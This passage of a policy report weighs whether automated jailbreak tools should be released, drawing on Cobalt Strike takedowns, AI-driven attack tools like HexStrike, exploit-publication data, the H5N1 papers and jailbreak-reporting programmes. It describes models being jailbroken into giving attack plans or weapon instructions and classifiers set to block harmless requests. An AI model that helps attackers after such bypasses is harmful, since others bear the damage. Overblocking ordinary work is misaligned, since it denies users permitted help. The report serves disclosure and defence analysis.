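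Police joined in on a larger scale in the summer of 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners spent a week acting against 690 unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. They seized servers and told providers what they were hosting. By the end of the week, 593 copies (86%) were offline. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (March 2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80% and that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States was now less than a week. It attributed much of this to automated takedown notices.

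These figures come from the company whose product was misused, and they count copies of Cobalt Strike, not attacks. An attacker who loses a Cobalt Strike server can switch to another tool, such as the free Meterpreter, so ransomware may have fallen by much less than 80%, or not at all. The campaign still shows that publishers and police can make one popular tool considerably harder to misuse years after criminals adopted it.

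Criminals' use of Cobalt Strike supports part of the second claim. Criminals will adopt a tool made for defenders if it does something they need, in this case controlling a hacked network. So far they have had little need for a tool that generates jailbreaks.

Enforcement against jailbreak tools would also work differently. A criminal using Cobalt Strike needs a server on the internet, which investigators can find, and an unlicensed copy infringes Fortra's copyright. A jailbreak tool can run on a laptop, and toolkits such as PyRIT are freely available, so there are no illegal copies to pursue. If the target is a hosted model, though, its developer sees every attempt and has a chance to intervene, unlike the tool's maker.

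### AI tools that attack networks

HexStrike AI and Villager are programs in which an AI model chooses and runs ordinary hacking software. They attack computer networks, not AI models, but like automated jailbreak tools, they are new, mostly free, and built to replace skilled human work with software. HexStrike and similar programs are therefore a useful test of how quickly criminals adopt tools of this kind.

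The first reports were alarming but based on little evidence. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* reported in September 2025 that criminals had discussed using HexStrike on newly disclosed flaws within hours of the tool's release, and that some claimed it made attacks much faster. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* notes that the evidence consisted of screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". Such posts show interest, but people on criminal forums often exaggerate.

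Better evidence comes from Assured (2026), which reports that the attacker behind the firewall break-ins was using HexStrike in December 2025. Within eight weeks the attacker had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON, which sent information about victims' networks to models such as DeepSeek and Claude and got back step-by-step attack plans.

The same attacker also had a third public tool, CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program by a developer in China. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found it running on the server that Amazon had identified. The program had been public for less than three months. Between January 20 and February 26, 2026, Team Cymru saw it at 21 internet addresses, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and called this a sharp increase in use. Some of those addresses could belong to legitimate testers, and only the one from Amazon's investigation has a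 clear link to crime.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used HexStrike and a similar program, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The programs mapped the targets' systems and looked for flaws with little human supervision. Google does not report that they led to a break-in.

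The evidence on Villager is weaker. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals could adopt the tool as they did Cobalt Strike. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* repeated the comparison. Testers, students and security companies also download such programs, so the download count shows interest in Villager but doesn't establish that criminals were using it.

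At least one criminal of modest skill thus adopted an AI-driven attack tool within months of its release, which makes the second claim more believable for jailbreak tools. The attacker quickly replaced HexStrike, which also suggests that withdrawing a public tool may achieve little once people have seen how it works, since AI can help them build their own. The attacker's plans referred to academic research on AI attack agents, which Amazon took as a sign that the attacker follows the literature, but an AI model wrote those plans and may have added the references itself.

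The same cases suggest why jailbreak tools have been less popular. HexStrike automates hours of tedious work on each target. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that state-linked hackers got help from the company's Gemini models by asking them to act as a security expert, a prompt that takes a minute to write. While such prompts keep working, an automated search for jailbreaks saves an attacker very little time.

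### Published exploit code

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Researchers often publish exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and critics say this arms criminals. Exploit publication is the only one of the analogies with large data sets, because public catalogues record when each flaw, patch and exploit appeared.

The raw association between publishing exploit code and attacks is strong. The first *Prioritization to Prediction* report, from the security research firm Cyentia Institute, found that attackers were seven times as likely to use a flaw if someone had published exploit code for it. Volume 7, from 2021, covers almost 60,000 flaws disclosed from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used 20% of the flaws with published code (1.3 / 6.5) and about 2.6% of the rest (2.4 /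 93.5). Cyentia also found that, among the flaws attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation, across six times as many organisations.

But about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no published exploit code. Publication is clearly not a requirement for an attack.

#### Why the association misleads

Serious flaws attract both researchers and criminals, so flaws with published exploits would be attacked more often even if publication had no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws and 9,000 minor ones, and attackers use 20% of the serious flaws and 1% of the minor ones whether or not anyone publishes an exploit. Researchers prefer serious flaws, so they publish exploits for 500 of the serious ones and 500 of the minor ones.

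| | Flaws | Flaws attackers use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With published exploit | 500 serious, 500 minor | 100 + 5 = 105 | 10.5% |
| Without | 500 serious, 8,500 minor | 100 + 85 = 185 | 2.1% |

In this invented example, attackers are five times as likely to use a flaw if an exploit for it has been published, even though publication had no effect on their choice. A real sevenfold association could therefore reflect a large effect of publication, a small effect or none.

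Following the same flaws over time removes part of this problem, because a flaw does not become more serious on the day someone publishes an exploit. Cyentia's first report found that detected attacks increased fivefold when exploit code came out. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers were using before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume grew by up to 100,000 times afterward.

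Disclosure often brings a patch, news coverage and exploit code at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them attackers responded to. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that a few skilled attackers find a flaw first and publication lets many others use it. The same could happen if someone published a jailbreak that only a few people knew about.

#### Exploits that come out before the patch

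The seventh Cyentia report examined whether publishing an exploit before a patch exists helps or hurts, using data from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million computers and other devices. When the exploit came before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took slightly longer to fix the flaws (63 days, compared with 53). Security companies were also slower to release the signatures that detect attacks. The Cyentia Institute concluded that early publication harms defenders and said it had ruled out all other explanations.

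That conclusion is too strong. The researchers measured attack times from the date of the patch, so if a patch is late for any reason, the attacks will seem early. People may also be more likely to publish an exploit before the patch when criminals are already using the flaw. And Kenna Security, which commissioned the study, sells software that ranks which flaws companies should fix first, based partly on exploit code. There is no sign of faster patching, however, so the data do count against the idea that early exploits make organisations patch sooner.

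An older study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), found a benefit to full disclosure. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws they had first reported privately. In the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms, but also end sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same. They infer that firms put countermeasures in place more quickly, which made attackers give up.

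The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred faster countermeasures, which can include blocking an attack without repairing the flaw, while Cyentia measured repairs. Mitra and Ransbotham also studied how flaws are disclosed, whereas Cyentia studied the publication of code that exploits them. Neither study could assign flaws to a disclosure method at random. Mitra and Ransbotham say their results do not show that limited disclosure is better, and they warn that less sophisticated organisations may suffer more of the harm from any disclosure.

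#### A natural experiment with Mythos

The best recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 the participants included Apple, Google and Microsoft, while companies from China and Russia could not take part. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the launch to study what happens when companies suddenly disclose many more flaws.

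Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, both their disclosures and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by at least two-thirds. The number of their flaws that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month.

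More published exploits did not lead to a visible increase in attacks. Mosk describes exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked, because attackers ignore most published exploits and often use unpublished code. The estimates, which cover 13 named firms with access, rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

The result is encouraging for defenders, but two features of Glasswing limit how far it applies to jailbreak tools. Only defenders had the model, whereas attackers and defenders get a published jailbreak tool at the same time. The companies were also disclosing flaws in their own products, which they could fix. The study is therefore better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for publishing an attack tool.

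#### One jailbreak or a machine for finding them

A single published jailbreak is much like a published exploit. It uses one weakness, may help people who could not have found it themselves, and stops working once the developer fixes that weakness. An automated jailbreak tool is closer to a program that writes exploits, because it can look for a new jailbreak after each fix.

*PoCEvolve* (2026) presents a program that writes demonstration exploits for ordinary software by analyzing patches. The paper also examines 26,803 flaws with a patch on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For 97.1% of them, programmers had written the fix before the flaw became public, with a median gap of 18 days. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, so the share among all flaws is lower. Because anyone can read an open-source patch, attackers can use the time before disclosure to work out the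 flaw.

Developers of hosted AI models have the advantage that an updated classifier runs on their own computers, so attackers cannot read the change and have to test the model to discover what it now blocks. But fixing one jailbreak rarely removes the underlying weakness. Correcting a faulty line of code usually fixes that flaw for good, whereas the UK AI Security Institute expected more red teaming of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed.

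### The H5N1 experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between humans. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. The teams argued that knowing the mutations would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that someone would use the papers to start a pandemic, or that a laboratory repeating the work would have an accident.

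In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The request was unusual and raised the question of who would be allowed to see the missing details. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted about a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The US board then reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. Both papers came out in full by the end of June 2012.

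The dispute ended in publication, but it also led the US government to introduce a policy in March 2012 for reviewing certain dangerous research before and during the work, when there is still time to change or stop it. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, several people have usually read it, and the only options left are to publish it, cut it or suppress it.

There is no publicly known attack based on either H5N1 paper. This is weak evidence about whether publication was wise, since such an attack would be very rare and even a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large benefit. Nor has anyone measured how much the papers helped vaccine makers or health agencies. The H5N1 case is harder to assess than software exploits, where researchers can count attacks across thousands of flaws, because it involves only two papers and the worst outcome has not occurred.

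Jailbreak tools resemble the H5N1 papers mainly in the harm they could cause. Jailbreaking an average chatbot cannot cause anything close to a pandemic, but jailbreaking a model that could substantially help someone make a dangerous virus might. A tool that found such a jailbreak would carry some of the same risk as the papers.

### When publication helps defenders

People who defend publishing AI attack tools often borrow arguments from computer security: criminals will find the flaw anyway, secrecy is a poor defence, and defenders need to understand the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that these arguments are often right about software flaws but do not automatically apply to AI.

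Shevlane and Dafoe consider how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on the form of publication. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, who could write the code themselves, while finished code also helps people who could not.

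On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe likewise ask whether they already knew about the problem and can use the information. Three further conditions matter:

- Enough people have to work on a solution after the publication.
- An effective solution has to be possible. A weakness in the foundations of a system is harder to remove than a superficial one.
- The solution has to reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost. The owner of a website can protect every visitor with one change, but nobody can do that for hardware in millions of buildings.

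Software flaws meet these conditions well, because a patch often takes only weeks to write and updates can deliver it automatically. Physical locks meet them poorly because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a clash between two professions, each with rules that suited its own kind of flaw. Nuclear research meets the conditions least well, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

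Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one early case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A software update cannot change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would solve the problem, since attackers can train their systems to avoid a detector. They cited Grover, a fake-news generator that its developers released to help defenders. After a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

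#### Applying the argument to jailbreaks

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT about models that imitate people, whereas a jailbreak exploits a flaw in a model's safeguards. Developers can change those safeguards, so reporting the flaw can help defenders, much as reporting a software flaw does. But fixing the jailbreak doesn't solve the social problem that follows, because it won't help someone who has already received a convincing scam written by the jailbroken model.

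Their point about foundations also matters, but how much depends on what someone publishes. Developers can usually block a particular jailbreak with a fairly superficial change, but they do not know how to make a model immune to all jailbreaks. Publishing a general method for finding them therefore gives defenders a problem they can only partly solve.

The Goldilocks zone for a jailbreak tool probably contains people who can run a program from the internet and recognise a useful answer but could not design an effective search, such as operators of wrapper services. Complete beginners may fall below it because they cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. State agencies may be above it, although Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by what the most capable attackers could do without it.

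Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, the field would publish things that nobody should have published. They suggest that a researcher instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This weakens part of the defence that Yu and colleagues gave for GPTFUZZER, that any dedicated team could have built something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would accept the other part, that attackers already had working jailbreaks, because it concerns what attackers have now and not what other researchers might do.

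### Where hosted and open-weight models fit

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most in Shevlane and Dafoe's argument. The entries for AI models assume that someone has published a tool that finds jailbreaks for them.

| Case | Can defenders fix the flaw? | How fast, and who does it? | Does one fix reach everyone? | Does the attacker have substitutes? | Worst plausible outcome |
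|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploit | Usually | Often before publication, by the software's maker | Only with automatic updates | Often, in other flaws | Widespread break-ins |
| Hacking tools, including AI-driven ones | There is no single flaw, but defenders can detect the tools and shut down servers | Months or years, by police and security companies | No | Yes, many | Ransomware in hospitals and other vital services |
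| Master-key weakness | Only by replacing the system | Years, by each building's owner | No | Yes, such as lock-picking | Burglary |
| H5N1 papers | Partly, with vaccines and drugs | Months or more, by manufacturers and health agencies | No | Few | A pandemic |
| Jailbreaks of a hosted model | One at a time | Days or weeks, by the developer | Yes, immediately | Depends on how far ahead the model is | Depends on the model's abilities |
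| Jailbreaks of an open-weight model | Only in later versions | Never for existing copies | No | Yes, an uncensored copy of the same model | Depends on the model's abilities |

A hosted model is easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect, because users do not have to install anything. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which followed 473 flaws that attackers had used, found that organisations took about a month after a patch to fix half of their vulnerable systems. The seventh volume found that the time varied by product, from about 22 days for Google and Microsoft software to roughly 900 for Linux and SAP.

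A simple calculation shows what those delays mean. If organisations fix a constant proportion of the remaining systems each day, the average system stays vulnerable for

average exposure = time to fix half / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The average exposure after a patch is then about 32 days for Google and Microsoft products and about 1,300 days, or three and a half years, for Linux and SAP. When the developer of a hosted model blocks a jailbreak, the exposure after the fix is zero. For an existing copy of an open-weight model it has no end, as with the master-key locks, because the developer cannot reach the copy.

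The column on substitutes suggests that publication is less dangerous for open-weight models than this makes it seem. Anyone who can download the model can usually also download an uncensored copy, so the tool gives attackers little they don't already have. Defenders also gain less than they would with a hosted model, because they can use what they learn only in later versions. A tool that works on open-weight models therefore changes little for either side. A published tool can matter a great deal to both sides when it works on a hosted model that is well ahead of the alternatives, because attackers have no good substitute and the developer can protect all users from any jailbreak it finds first.

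A quick fix protects people only if it arrives before the attacker has finished. By Anthropic's reasoning, a would-be weapon builder needs a model's help for weeks or months, so a developer who blocks the jailbreak within a week cuts off that help before most of the work is done. A fraudster who needs one good script, or an intruder who needs one working exploit, may finish within an hour, before the fix arrives. Fast fixes therefore help most against slow projects, which include the worst outcomes in the table, provided that the developer discovers the jailbreak and the attacker's tool does not quickly find another.

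## Whether to publish and release the tools

The fifth claim is that automated jailbreak tools help attackers do more harm than they help developers prevent. This could apply to developers privately testing their own models with the tools, or to anyone releasing the tools publicly. The evidence that the tools are beneficial is much stronger for private use.

### What defenders gain

The clearest measured gain comes from Anthropic's first set of classifiers, which stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked but used almost a quarter more computing power. To train them, Anthropic had a model write examples, then automatically reworked many of them to resemble known jailbreaks.

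Defenses built by imitating known jailbreaks protect less well against new ones. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for new attacks, got past even Anthropic's latest classifier nearly every time in a small test. Developers can therefore struggle to stop an attack even when they know how it works.

OpenAI used automated red teaming to strengthen GPT-5.6, and its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. The two models differ in many ways, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from automated red teaming.

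The best-documented repair of a single flaw is Anthropic's fix to Claude Fable 5. Within 18 days of the US order that led to the model's suspension, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique almost every time. The repair also made the model noticeably worse at debugging for legitimate users. People had found the technique partly by hand, but a developer can also train a classifier on techniques that a program finds.

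CNAS notes that developers facing attacks as powerful as Boundary Point often overcorrect and block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Suppose that 100,000 requests include 10 malicious ones, and that a classifier stops eight of those along with 1% of the harmless requests. A stricter setting that stops all 10 malicious requests but 3% of the harmless ones would block about 2,000 more harmless requests to stop two more malicious ones. That may be worthwhile if the malicious requests concern a biological weapon, but hardly if they concern a phishing email. Better attack tools can therefore lead developers to block more of ordinary users' harmless requests, even if no criminal ever runs the tools.

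These gains did not require anyone to publish an attack program. Public release mainly helps people outside the large AI companies. A hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's model can test the chatbot with a free toolkit such as PyRIT before patients use it. Academics can compare models by running the same attacks on each. No study appears to have measured how much harm such testing prevents.

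### Between secrecy and full release

A research team with a working tool can publish little beyond its results, as *Red-TTT* did. This warns developers, customers and officials of a weakness without giving attackers anything to run. But outsiders cannot check the results, which is a serious drawback because automated judges often count useless answers as successes, and developers cannot repair a safeguard from a percentage alone.

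A team can explain its method but withhold the prompts that worked, as Hagendorff and colleagues did with the instructions for their attacker models. This stops people who can only copy prompts, but a skilled reader may be able to write new ones from the description. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives another reason to withhold some prompts. A developer that has seen every example can block those examples without fixing the underlying weakness, so Transluce may hold back a few to test the fix.

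Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix the flaw. For the most serious flaws, including universal jailbreaks, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. The deadline gives a slow developer a reason to hurry, but if the developer misses it, criminals may learn of a jailbreak that still works.

An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose one criminal group already knows a jailbreak, 20 groups would use it after publication, and the developer would take 200 days to fix it without a deadline. Without a deadline, total exposure would be 200 group-days. If publication were set for day 60 and the developer finished the fix on day 50, exposure would fall to 50 group-days. If the developer finished on day 80, exposure would rise to 60 + (20 × 20) = 460 group-days. In this example, the deadline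 reduces exposure as long as the fix comes less than a week after publication.

Delaying release works less well for a tool that can find a new jailbreak after each fix, because there may never be a safe time to release it.

Giving the code only to vetted researchers keeps it with people likely to use it for defence and creates a record of who has it. However, the selection tends to favour insiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to join the company's access programmes. The restriction would also end permanently if anyone leaked the code.

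Releasing everything lets anyone check the results, and it helps small companies that vetting schemes would leave out. Capable attackers could probably build something similar anyway. But nobody can recall the program if a later, stronger model makes it more dangerous.

The right choice depends mostly on which models the tool works against. Full release adds little risk if the tool works only on ordinary chatbots or open-weight models, because attackers can already use uncensored models. If the tool reliably beats the safeguards of a hosted model with rare abilities, the team should report its findings privately and share the code only with vetted researchers, at least until freely available models have the same abilities.

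The fifth claim is therefore weak for private use, which has brought measurable gains and doesn't help attackers unless the tool leaks. For public release, the claim is neither proven nor disproven, because there is no documented crime involving such a tool and no one has measured the benefit. It is most plausible for tools that work on the strongest hosted models.

### What researchers release in practice

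*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer networks. Half released something an attacker could use directly, with 21 releasing code and another six including the offensive prompts. Four papers stated that the researchers had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not mention whether the code was available.

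Fifty-seven percent of the papers acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete step to prevent it, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice against AI attackers. The 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts reported no other concrete precaution. By contrast, 91% of all the papers described measures to protect the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

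The teams that released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those that released neither (70%, against 44%). They also more often offered at least general advice to defenders, so carelessness alone does not explain the releases.

In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none of the papers mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. Happe and Cito traced much of the later work to two early papers, and prompts that suppress refusals go back to those two. Happe and Cito wrote one of these papers themselves, so their criticism applies to their own work too. They point out that they could judge only what each paper reported, and some teams may have contacted a provider without saying so.

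These figures may not apply to papers on jailbreaking. Most of the agents used well-known techniques against computer networks, so their builders usually had no new flaw to report and no obvious company to notify. A jailbreak paper concerns particular models, whose developers the researchers can contact. The jailbreak is also the paper's main finding, whereas the agent builders used jailbreaks only as a step in their work. Jailbreak researchers are therefore probably more likely to notify a developer.

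The tendency to acknowledge a risk without reducing it is more likely to carry over, because researchers in both fields need reviewers and readers to be able to reproduce their work. Six leading security conferences now have ethics requirements and can reject papers that don't meet them. Happe and Cito doubt this will change much, since authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms. They recommend that conferences ask about release decisions and help for defenders, and that researchers report bypassed safeguards to the provider.

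### Telling the developer

Private reporting fails if nobody at the company responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and reports that even companies where it has contacts dispute how serious a finding is and do not guarantee that they will act on it.

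Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only 11 companies had policies that mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports about them.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of frontier models with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to biological and other mass-casualty weapons, both rely on bounty programmes that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.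 OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Such agreements can prevent a researcher from warning a competitor that a jailbreak also works on its model. The public and governments cannot see how many serious jailbreaks the companies receive or how quickly they fix them. Some researchers therefore refuse to sign. People outside the programmes can still use a web form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which invites anyone to submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook this form when they argue that outsiders have no safe way to report a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon.

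The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a flaw that one company rates as critical may be a low priority for another. They like to advertise that their models have withstood red teaming, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better-paid and more open reporting. Anthropic publishes its terms, which makes their account of the contracts easy to confirm. Their claim that companies understate severity is harder to test while the reports remain secret.

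#### The companies' reasons

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company thinks such programmes are the wrong format for reporting problems with a model's content and asks people to report them inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

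Piao and colleagues found two more of Google's reasons in its policies: a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session", and preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for an offensive joke that only the person who asked for it sees, but not for help with a weapon, because the victims are other people. The second is probably correct but is not sufficient, since a company can fix an individual jailbreak without being able to prevent every future one. Google also says that fixes require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

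Other companies told researchers that they exclude certain AI flaws because the results are hard to reproduce, the model is behaving as expected, or the effect on security is too small. These are reasonable reasons to reject a weak report, but they do not justify refusing to read any reports.

The most practical objection is that a company could receive far too many reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event at the DEF CON hacking conference where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The organisers introduced rewards of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400. Most participants used an ordinary web interface,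 whereas someone with an automated tool could produce thousands of jailbreaks overnight.

Automation could also make each report more useful. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends that researchers state how often a harmful answer appears across relevant prompts, which a program can measure much more easily than a person can. If companies required this figure and accepted one report per technique, automated tools would help reviewers distinguish a general weakness from a chance result.

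Companies have a sound reason to keep a jailbreak confidential until it is fixed, since publishing it earlier would help criminals. They also have some reason to keep the details secret for longer, because even a fixed jailbreak may help attackers find a similar one. Neither reason justifies a permanent ban on saying that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long it took to fix.

Companies may also leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that if a developer documents a risk, people who are later harmed could use the record to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this discourages companies from replying, but they offer no direct evidence that it has.

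### Better ways to report

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that submitters can tell other affected companies and can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Its rules resemble those of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws, under which Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish if they coordinate the date with it.

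Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's open cyber programme and its closed biology programme to outside pressure, because the suspension gave the company a strong reason to show that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously. The difference in danger may also explain part of it, since defenders can patch software after someone publishes an attack but have no comparable way to protect people from a new virus. Even so, Anthropic could let biology researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after it has been fixed without releasing anything dangerous.

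#### FLARE-AI and a shared clearing house

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but a researcher normally has to report it to each developer separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that reporting to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. It describes FLARE-AI, a system that produces a single report for all of them. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. At its launch in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

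FLARE-AI can also send reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, where appropriate, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give a flaw a public identification number so businesses using the model know about it.

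Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would check who submitted each report, grade the jailbreak against shared criteria and notify all affected developers at once. After a limited time for fixes, the researcher could publish and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long each company took to fix them.

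A clearing house would address the problems of missing channels, permanent secrecy and self-grading, but it would also put many unrepaired jailbreaks in one place. A thief or spy who broke in could obtain working attacks on several leading models. The clearing house would need strong security, and it could reduce the risk by deleting the working prompts once the developers had them. It would also depend on companies taking part, including those that now ignore reports.

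Developers already have a more limited arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 that lets members of the industry group share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed it. Outsiders do not know how often members use it, and independent researchers still need their own way to take part.

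#### Protection for good-faith researchers

Testing a model's safeguards usually breaks its terms of service, so a researcher risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. They found that fear of these penalties leads researchers to study less sensitive problems or share their findings only with close contacts. They propose a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue over research done in good faith, and a technical safe harbour, in which companies promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts.

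Longpre and colleagues adapt a US Justice Department definition of good faith, under which a person tests a system only to find or fix flaws, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to improve safety. Since 2022, the department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

The technical safe harbor, which protects researchers from account bans, matters most for automated tools because they fail many times before they succeed. It is also the easiest part of the proposal to abuse, because a criminal posing as a researcher could keep searching for jailbreaks without risking a ban. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, which would make impersonation harder and prevent companies from choosing only friendly testers. Companies could instead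 give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal, but an automated search could not continue during the appeal.

Some legal protection already exists. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that did not. But a clause may offer little protection to someone testing jailbreaks if the same policy excludes jailbreaks. Transluce may publish without advance notice if a developer offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, which gives companies an incentive to protect them.

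New legislation may not fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclosure group Disclose.io, found that none of ten US state bills on frontier AI included a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers and do not directly restrict researchers, but a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", which could encourage them to block legitimate security work that resembles an attack.

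### The law on hacking tools

A promise from an AI company cannot protect a researcher from criminal law. Many countries restrict hacking tools, and their laws have to distinguish criminals from the security professionals who use the same software.

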